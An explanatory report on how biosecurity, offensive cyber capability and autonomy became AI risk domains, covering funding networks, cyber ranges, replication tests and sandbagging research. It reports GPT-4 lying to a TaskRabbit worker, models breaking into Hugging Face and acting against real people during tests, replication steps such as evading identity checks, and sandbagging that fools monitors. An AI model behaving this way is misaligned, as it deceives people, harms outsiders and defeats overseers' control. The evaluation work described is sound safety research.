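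The giving continued after ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy records that in 2023 the Johns Hopkins centre received another $10 million and NTI received $7.8 million, partly to make it harder to order dangerous genetic material. Its *SecureBio — General Support* lists $4 million in November 2024. The grant most directly linked to AI testing was one of the smallest. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, describes $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how a group of human experts performed on SecureBio's virology test. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity, and gave viruses engineered with AI tools as one reason.

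RAND, which had compared attack planning with and without a chatbot, received money for both technology policy and biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy reports a further $14 million, given by May 2024, for RAND's biosecurity work. In all three cases the donor let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money.

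### The Politico articles and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". Critics feared that the fellows' interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate problems. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so "covertly" is a strong word, though someone meeting a fellow in a Senate office might not know who paid them.

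A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded new groups, some of which wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Most of the groups were linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities.

Politico's second article, in December 2023, was about RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised it in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which deals with safety and security. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND had helped. A RAND spokesperson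 later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Jeff Alstott, who directed a RAND centre on technology and security, made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Cruz found all six in the order. This supports the claim that RAND influenced it, but officials could have arrived at some of the same ideas independently.

Both sides agree that RAND took part but disagree about how much. Cruz saw the order as a plan to control speech, so he was not a neutral judge. He also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, which misstates the source of its money.

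The letter also names the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funds and which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sat on Horizon's board and was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He transferred that stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

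The same article traces the network back to 2021. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, more than all the biosecurity grants in the table. He then worked in the White House until June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan replied that he broke no rules and took orders only from Biden and his senior aides, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Buchanan's case shows the network's access to the White House but has little to do with biology, since he is best known for limiting exports of advanced chips to China.

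### Did the money build the pool of experts?

The evidence for this claim is good. Open Philanthropy paid directly to train biosecurity leaders, and it backed the Johns Hopkins centre partly because people trained there had gone on to government jobs. Staff also moved from the donor to its recipients. Jaime Yassif investigated the 2017 grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI for Open Philanthropy, then joined NTI as a senior fellow on a project that Open Philanthropy funded.

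Some participants in the 2023 debate came from this group. Kevin Esvelt, who had the idea for the MIT classroom exercise, belonged to SecureBio, which had received its first grant in November 2022. RAND received money from the donor and contributed to the executive order.

Rocco Casagrande, the most influential expert of 2023, had a different background, however. He was a former United Nations weapons inspector, and Anthropic paid his firm to test its models. The Johns Hopkins centre was already eighteen years old by the time of the first grant in the table. The donor enlarged an existing profession and made part of it less dependent on government contracts. It is less clear how many of the people who tested AI models came through the programmes the donor paid for.

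### Did it put biology first?

Open Philanthropy tried to change what biosecurity experts worked on. In 2017 it noted that the Johns Hopkins centre gave global catastrophes a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, and it planned to give the centre feedback on which projects to prioritise. The centre agreed to spend about a third of its money and staff time on such catastrophes. AI developers later worried about the same kind of catastrophe.

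But officials had their own reasons to worry about biological weapons, and had been preparing for biological terrorism long before anyone could ask a chatbot about it. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to a large federal effort, including Project BioShield, for which Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines, more than ninety times the total of the grants counted above. In 2005 the Johns Hopkins centre ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state facing a smallpox attack.

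The Covid-19 pandemic revived interest in biosecurity. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to three former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The National Security Commission on AI had named engineered pathogens as a threat in 2021, and Senator Blumenthal mentioned pandemic-grade viruses at the July 2023 hearing before any witness spoke.

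Government work on biosecurity is only part of the explanation, because officials' interest rises and falls. Open Philanthropy believed that the Johns Hopkins centre had influenced policy strongly around 2001 and less clearly in the years before 2017, partly because officials had lost interest. Its grants helped keep independent experts at work until interest returned, so when AI companies and senators wanted advice in 2023, they could find people who had already thought about deliberate pandemics.

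Open Philanthropy was therefore probably one cause of biology's priority, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one. Covid also drew attention to pandemics, and nobody can know how the Senate would have responded to Casagrande and Amodei if there had been no recent pandemic.

### Did it distort the priority?

This claim has the weakest support. A critic would have to show both that biology received more attention than the evidence justified and that the funding was the reason. There is a case for the first point, because biology became the leading concern before anyone had published a controlled test.

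The claim that the grants determined the recipients' conclusions is harder to support, because people who worked for the recipients did not all agree. RAND accepted $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and reported the following January that existing models had not measurably changed the risk of an attack. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins centre and Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, to which Open Philanthropy later gave $6.5 million, were among the scientists who doubted the warnings in 2023.

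A donor can influence a field by choosing which questions to fund, without influencing the answers. Researchers with biosecurity grants study biosecurity, and even a finding of no effect keeps the subject in the news. The Washington Examiner noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, which also gives the donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. This is the most plausible form of the complaint, but whether the result is a distortion depends on how dangerous AI-assisted biology is, and experts still disagree about that.

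The critics also disagreed with each other. Those in Politico's October article worried that Congress would neglect present harms, while Cruz thought the government was regulating too much. Both articles were about AI policy as a whole, in which a fellow might work on chip exports or model testing, and neither was mainly about biology.

The financial interest is real, but it does not clearly favor either stricter or looser safety rules. Cruz argued that such rules protect established AI companies from competition. But those companies also lose customers because of biological safeguards. Researchers complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026.

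### What happened after the White House lost its experts

President Trump's second administration was close to a test of whether the priority depended on well-placed advisers. If it had, the priority should have faded when they left.

The White House biosecurity team shrank quickly in 2025. At times nobody there worked on biosecurity full time, according to the Inquirer's sources. The White House removed the entire staff of its pandemic office and closed a National Security Council unit on health security. Trump also revoked Biden's order on AI and told officials to rewrite the policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA by August 2025. A year after that deadline, they had not published a new version. The few people covering biosecurity in this period included a junior fellow without a security clearance, an Air Force doctor and a part-timer from RAND. A White House official said that the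 administration had been developing policy for over a year and that the screening policy it inherited was inadequate.

The companies did not follow the government's lead. Anthropic tightened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July, when it also invited more than 50 government experts to its headquarters to discuss biological defence. By then, company policy on biology did not depend on pressure from Washington, and it may never have.

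Government policy depended more on which experts were involved. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can volunteer new models for government review before release. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reported that the review covers hacking but not biology. Biden's order, which RAND helped with, covered both. The lack of specialists may explain the difference, but officials were also responding to that spring's models, which had just proved able to break into computer networks.

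In the same week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI sent a letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders and customers. Their reason was that AI might soon give attackers knowledge they used to lack. Many large suppliers already make these checks voluntarily. The letter is good evidence that rival companies shared the concern, but it committed them to little, because the new duties would fall on the DNA sellers. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, so policy groups were still partly setting the agenda. OpenAI announced a biodefence programme on the same day.

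By August the White House was again interested in biological risks from AI. OpenAI had briefed it and about half a dozen agencies on them, and Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The pandemic office had reopened that spring, when Ebola spread in Africa. The newest models' hacking abilities had already led officials to accept more oversight of AI, which also helped efforts to address biological risks.

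The concern therefore continued after the network had lost most of its access to the White House, which is evidence against the idea that it depended on a few well-placed advisers. But the network itself was still active. RAND still had someone working part-time in the White House, the donor was spending more on biosecurity than before, and journalists described the cuts using a budget analysis from the Council on Strategic Risks. Nobody yet knows what officials and companies would do about AI and biology if the funding stopped as well.

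## How did offensive cyber capability become a standing domain?

Engineers were building machines that attack software before there were chatbots to test. Developers then trained language models on large amounts of code, and governments had agencies to deal with cyberattacks. Hacking joined the list of domains without the briefings, grants and classroom exercises that brought biology to officials' attention.

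### Machines that hacked before chatbots

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held its Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas in August 2016, and called it the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final. For over eight hours, their programs searched unfamiliar software for flaws, repaired what they found and looked for weaknesses in their opponents. The winner, Mayhem, won its makers $2 million and was invited to play against human experts at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. It finished last there, as Mike Walker, who ran the programme, had expected.

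DARPA wanted the machines for defence. It cited estimates that software flaws went ten months on average before anyone found and fixed them, and hoped to cut this to seconds (DARPA, 2016). But a program has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the same discovery, so the contest showed early on that automated hacking is dual-use.

The 2016 programs only analysed software. Language models acquired some of the same skill as a by-product, because developers wanted them to write code. CSIS adds that training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as programming. It also notes that a cyberattack can take place entirely online, so an attacker doesn't need a laboratory or rare materials to act on what a model produces.

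Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already took reports of attacks, advised companies and ran a certification scheme for basic security. It could treat AI as one more tool that attackers might use, whereas biosecurity experts had to convince officials in 2023 that chatbots were relevant to their work.

### From willingness to skill

In August 2023, the hacking conference DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming event with White House support. About 2,200 people spent up to 50 minutes each trying to make models from eight companies misbehave. The event provided little evidence about whether a model could hack. Its 21 challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, spread misinformation or discriminate.

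That December, Meta researchers released a set of tests specifically for cybersecurity, citing the growing use of AI coding assistants as their main reason. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family for two problems.

One test measured how often models write insecure code. The researchers searched public software for known insecure coding practices, then gave a model either the ten lines before the insecure code or a written description of the task. An automated detector checked whether the model wrote similarly insecure code. Models did so 30% of the time on average.

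The researchers also tested whether models would help with attacks. Security engineers wrote fragments of requests, which the researchers combined and expanded into 1,000 prompts covering ten types of activity in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A separate language model judged the answers. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests, and models specialised in coding complied more often.

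The 53% measures willingness more than skill, since the judge did not try to use the answers in an attack. The right figure is also hard to determine, because in some prompts the user claimed to be a security tester or asked for a harmless example, and a developer would want its model to help a real tester.

Meta had published two more editions by August 2024, adding tests of whether models could carry out attacks themselves, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). The insecure-code tests, by contrast, covered a problem that most developers leave out of their safety frameworks.

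Capture-the-flag contests tested skill more directly. The player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Scoring doesn't require paying a specialist to read the answers, as OpenAI had to for chemistry, because the text is either right or wrong.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from four professional-level contests for *Cybench* and had eight leading models attempt them by running commands on a computer. They measured each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without extra guidance, the models solved only tasks that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes. The researchers also split the tasks into smaller questions to measure partial progress.

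Cybench, a 2024 paper that tested AI models on tasks from capture-the-flag hacking contests, cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as one reason for the work, because the order had called for better ways to measure AI's cyber risks. Another reason was to provide tests that anyone could run, since OpenAI and the British government's AI Safety Institute used similar contests but kept their tasks private. Even a hard contest is easier than a real attack in one respect, because the player knows there is a flaw to find.

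### The British simulated networks

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window. It later moved to capture-the-flag tasks, and no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

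Because each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, "The Last Ones", an attacker who is already inside a small company's network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table shows these results and later ones.

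| Range | Model | Reported | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: includes industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
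| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since the difference between six successes and three could easily be chance. The first two ranges had no defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty.

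AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks. It measures a task's length by how long an expert would need to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is growth of almost six times a year.

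Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those six every time. The tasks stayed hard enough to measure progress only because AISI limited how much text a model could process on each one, so the estimates understate what the models can do with a higher limit.

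AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weakness planted for the models to find. AISI told the models to take control of the fictional company's research systems but gave no advice on how to do it. Both Astra models ran their own experiments and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The fastest run took five hours. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

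AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because they might have done better with a bigger budget or a human partner. But the result could well overestimate how they would do in a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

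In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at writing attack code. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber in September 2026 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. Its 2025 framework reserves this level for models that can, for example, devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported both ratings. This independent check matters because a developer can gain publicity by describing its own model as dangerous.

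### From forecasts to incidents

Until about 2025, most arguments for testing were forecasts, such as Brundage and colleagues' 2018 warning about tailored phishing. Evidence of misuse then accumulated. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. In late 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect and report AI use, so reports could have risen more than attacks.

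In 2026, models also caused harm while they were being tested. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with no internet connection.

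### Does hacking belong with the catastrophic risks?

Most cyberattacks do not meet the Frontier Model Forum's test of severe, hard-to-reverse harm, because companies can usually restore their systems from backups and few attacks kill anyone. The NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, was one of the most expensive attacks and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. That is far below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues gave as an example of extreme harm, but ten times the billion-dollar figure in California's law. Developers have not settled whether cyberattacks are harmful enough to need a threshold either, and Anthropic had none for them in 2025.

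Hacking skill is also unusually useful to defenders. In DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge, competing systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. If developers restricted these abilities too tightly, defenders would lose tools while determined attackers looked for other models.

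However, defenders benefit only if someone installs the repairs. The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but much old equipment in sectors such as energy is difficult or impossible to patch. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Patients can die while a hospital's systems are down, even if it later restores its files. Many organisations also run the same software, so one flaw can expose thousands at once.

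Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, recounts the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about later models and about what will happen when models without safeguards gain similar abilities. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Governments have begun testing such models too. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of a leading Chinese one as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

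Haigh warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that existing standards and tools can protect against such attacks, and that organisations urgently need to apply them. On that view, the danger is serious but manageable, and short of catastrophic.

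The incidents during testing are a stronger reason to keep cyber on the list, because they matter even if the damage from ordinary attacks is recoverable. Developers use isolated computers to study models that might be dangerous in any domain, and a model that can hack its way out makes all of that work less safe. The ability to hack also makes it harder for people to stop a model pursuing a goal they did not intend.

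## How did autonomy become a risk domain?

The fear that people might be unable to stop an AI system rests on an argument that predates models able to use a computer on their own. An AI pursuing almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and has plenty of money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to do either.

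In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could then win no more games, unless it was designed very carefully. Without that care, he expected it also to break into other machines to copy itself and to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*, arguing that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

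In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for Open Philanthropy, limited the argument to capable systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

OpenAI briefly argued in its GPT-4 system card that a system will fail at its goal if it doesn't survive long enough or can't get the minimum resources it needs, even if the goal mentions neither. The company cited mathematical work showing that seeking power is the best strategy for many types of agent, and evidence that existing models could identify power-seeking as a useful strategy.

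Neither finding shows that a model like GPT-4 would seek power. The mathematical results concern agents that choose the best available plan, and trained models are much less consistent than that. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has little use for money or other resources. A model that can explain why power is useful won't necessarily try to get it.

Testers also had trouble measuring a model's tendencies, because it might behave well in a laboratory and differently elsewhere. Its abilities were easier to measure. A developer can normally turn off a model that misbehaves, but not if the model can copy itself to computers that it pays for. A model that can't do this isn't much of a threat to human control, whatever its tendencies. The ability to keep itself running without human help therefore became a warning sign, although a model that has this ability may never use it.

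### The test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4, running on a rented cloud computer with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

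GPT-4 by itself only produces text, so ARC connected it to a simple program that ran the code it wrote and returned the results. The program also let the model reason step by step and pass work to copies of itself. ARC then gave it tasks that an escaping model might need to complete, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on its current server, and making a sensible plan that accounted for its own weak points.

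Another task was to hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

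The exchange showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie without anyone telling it to. It was weaker evidence that the model could escape, because ARC's testers had set the task and OpenAI did not describe how much they helped with the other steps. In its preliminary tests, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild".

ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the relevant tasks), although doing so might have improved its performance. It also never tested the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context window and better problem-solving, two areas where weaknesses had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the danger, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

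### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Later in 2023, ARC's evaluation team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Megan Kinniment and colleagues. The team was testing for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems it met in the outside world.

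Adaptation matters because a program can copy itself without being intelligent, as computer worms have done for decades. Defenders can study a worm and block it, but a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) might find another way in. Kinniment and colleagues added that it would be harder to set limits on what such a model could do, since it could keep acquiring tools and money after its developers finished testing it.

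Researchers built four agents, one using Anthropic's Claude and three using versions of GPT-4. They gave each agent a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of actions it could take. A human overseer watched and could intervene.

The agents attempted 12 tasks. An easy one was finding a password in a computer's files. Harder ones included finding shoes to resell at a profit on eBay, setting up an open-source language model and carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others.

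Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models, for example one trained with 100 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better algorithms. Developers would need to test models during training as well as afterwards. They also said that fine-tuning might make existing models much more capable agents, even if it was not aimed at replication.

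Like the GPT-4 test, the study did not test the danger directly. An agent that failed all 12 tasks was very unlikely to survive on its own, but one that passed them might still fail in reality, where it would have to do everything in sequence while people tried to stop it. The tests could therefore rule out the danger more reliably than they could show it existed.

ARC's evaluation team became METR, the nonprofit that later compared developers' safety policies. METR also proposed the general form of those policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) credits METR as its inspiration. The same small group tested GPT-4 for replication, helped define ARA and shaped the type of policy in which a developer could set a threshold for it. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set such a threshold by requiring stricter safeguards if a model showed certain early signs of ARA.

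### Why Anthropic turned to AI research

Anthropic replaced that trigger in October 2024, thirteen months after adopting it, with a checkpoint that a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically apply stricter safeguards.

Anthropic gave two reasons for changing the original trigger. The trigger had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company worked out what the threats were, and it now believed that models at that level did not need the stricter safeguards. It still linked the software tasks to replication, because it thought the ability to do them might precede a model's ability to earn money and use it to run copies of itself in operations that are hard to shut down.

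Anthropic's new threshold concerned the automation of AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic explained that such a model could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances, faster than the company could evaluate their risks. Such a model might also be an early sign that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

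Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years' worth of progress in one. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used for training grew about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the threshold is approximate.

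A model that crossed the threshold would need at least Anthropic's stricter security measures, designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also expected to require a strong argument that the model was not dangerously pursuing goals of its own. Concern about control therefore remained in the policy, but at a later stage.

Some readers thought Anthropic had weakened its promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic complained that the company had downgraded the replication trigger without explaining why. The policy's list of changes does include an explanation, but it is only a few sentences long and gives no evidence for its conclusion that the earlier level was too low.

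*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the new policy dealt only with security, while the 2023 policy had aimed at containment, which covers theft of the weights by the model itself as well as by people. Measures against outside thieves may not stop a model from copying itself out, because it already runs inside the company's systems.

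Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

### How OpenAI divided autonomy

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its first framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split it into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI continued to track self-improvement and moved the other two to its research categories.

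OpenAI tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in their effects or impossible to remedy. It judged that self-improvement met these tests because AI capabilities might suddenly accelerate in ways that were hard to follow, with severe consequences that were hard to predict. It also noted that it evaluated self-improvement differently from the other two tracked risks.

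OpenAI thought the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the tracked categories as areas where the company already had mature evaluations. Tests for replication did exist, as testers had been working on them for more than two years by then. It was less clear how a model that copied itself would kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is what OpenAI means by severe harm.

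OpenAI's definition made this harder to establish. A model counts under replication only if its illegal activities together cause severe harm without using any capability from a tracked category. If a model copied itself and then attacked a power grid, OpenAI would classify the danger under cyber. Excluding hacking, weapons and self-improvement leaves few catastrophes, which partly explains why the replication category looked immature.

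OpenAI still uses autonomy in judging other risks. In its cyber category, it worries that a model that can hack and act for long periods without direction could get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, leaving the company unable to manage any other risk. Once a model reaches the "High" level in any tracked category, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. The company can meet this requirement by showing, for instance, that the model can't carry out the harm by itself or that human and automated oversight would catch it.

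OpenAI rates a model "High" for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI has to improve its security at "High", and at "Critical" it must stop further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

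Self-improvement is easier for a company to observe than replication, because its own researchers use the models every day and it can compare the researchers' output with that of earlier years. But faster research becomes dangerous only if the resulting models are dangerous and safety work does not keep pace. By moving from replication to research, both companies chose a risk that they could measure sooner but that leads less directly to harm.

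### What the British government measures

Britain's AI Security Institute continued replication testing with a test set called RepliBench, which breaks the process into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. In one task the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to get past the identity checks that financial services run on new customers.

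AISI tracked models on 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves and keeping the copies running.

To escape, a model would have to complete the parts one after another without anyone noticing, so an average of 60% on separate tests doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. In a hypothetical case, a model with an independent 60% chance at each of the four parts would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The true figure could be lower, since AISI simplified the tasks and models were weakest at the later ones, or higher if a model could retry a failed step. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in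 reality or would try to.

By then, the institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Its results cover models released up to 2025, so they probably understate what models of late 2026 can do.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score would then no longer be reassuring, and the case for testing ability instead of inclination would weaken. AISI found that some models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that reasoned about sandbagging unprompted. It found none, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on what models wrote down as they worked, so it would have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

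AISI groups sandbagging with replication under loss of control. It also tests AI research skills, which largely replaced replication as a concern in company policies.

### Was the domain speculative?

Critics can fairly say that developers adopted autonomy as a domain without evidence that it was a real danger. In the introduction to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI called replication "speculative", though possible with sufficiently advanced systems. Tests in 2023 found that models were bad at replicating, and no one had seen a model escape and support itself. Biology also lacked controlled evidence in 2023, but people had made and used biological weapons before.

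One reply is that developers used replication as a tripwire, set well before the danger so that they would have time to prepare. A tripwire works only if models reach it before they become dangerous and if reaching it makes the developer act. The testing record supports the case for early warning. Models went from failing almost completely to passing most of AISI's simplified tasks in about two years, and a developer that waited for an escape before testing would have missed the whole rise.

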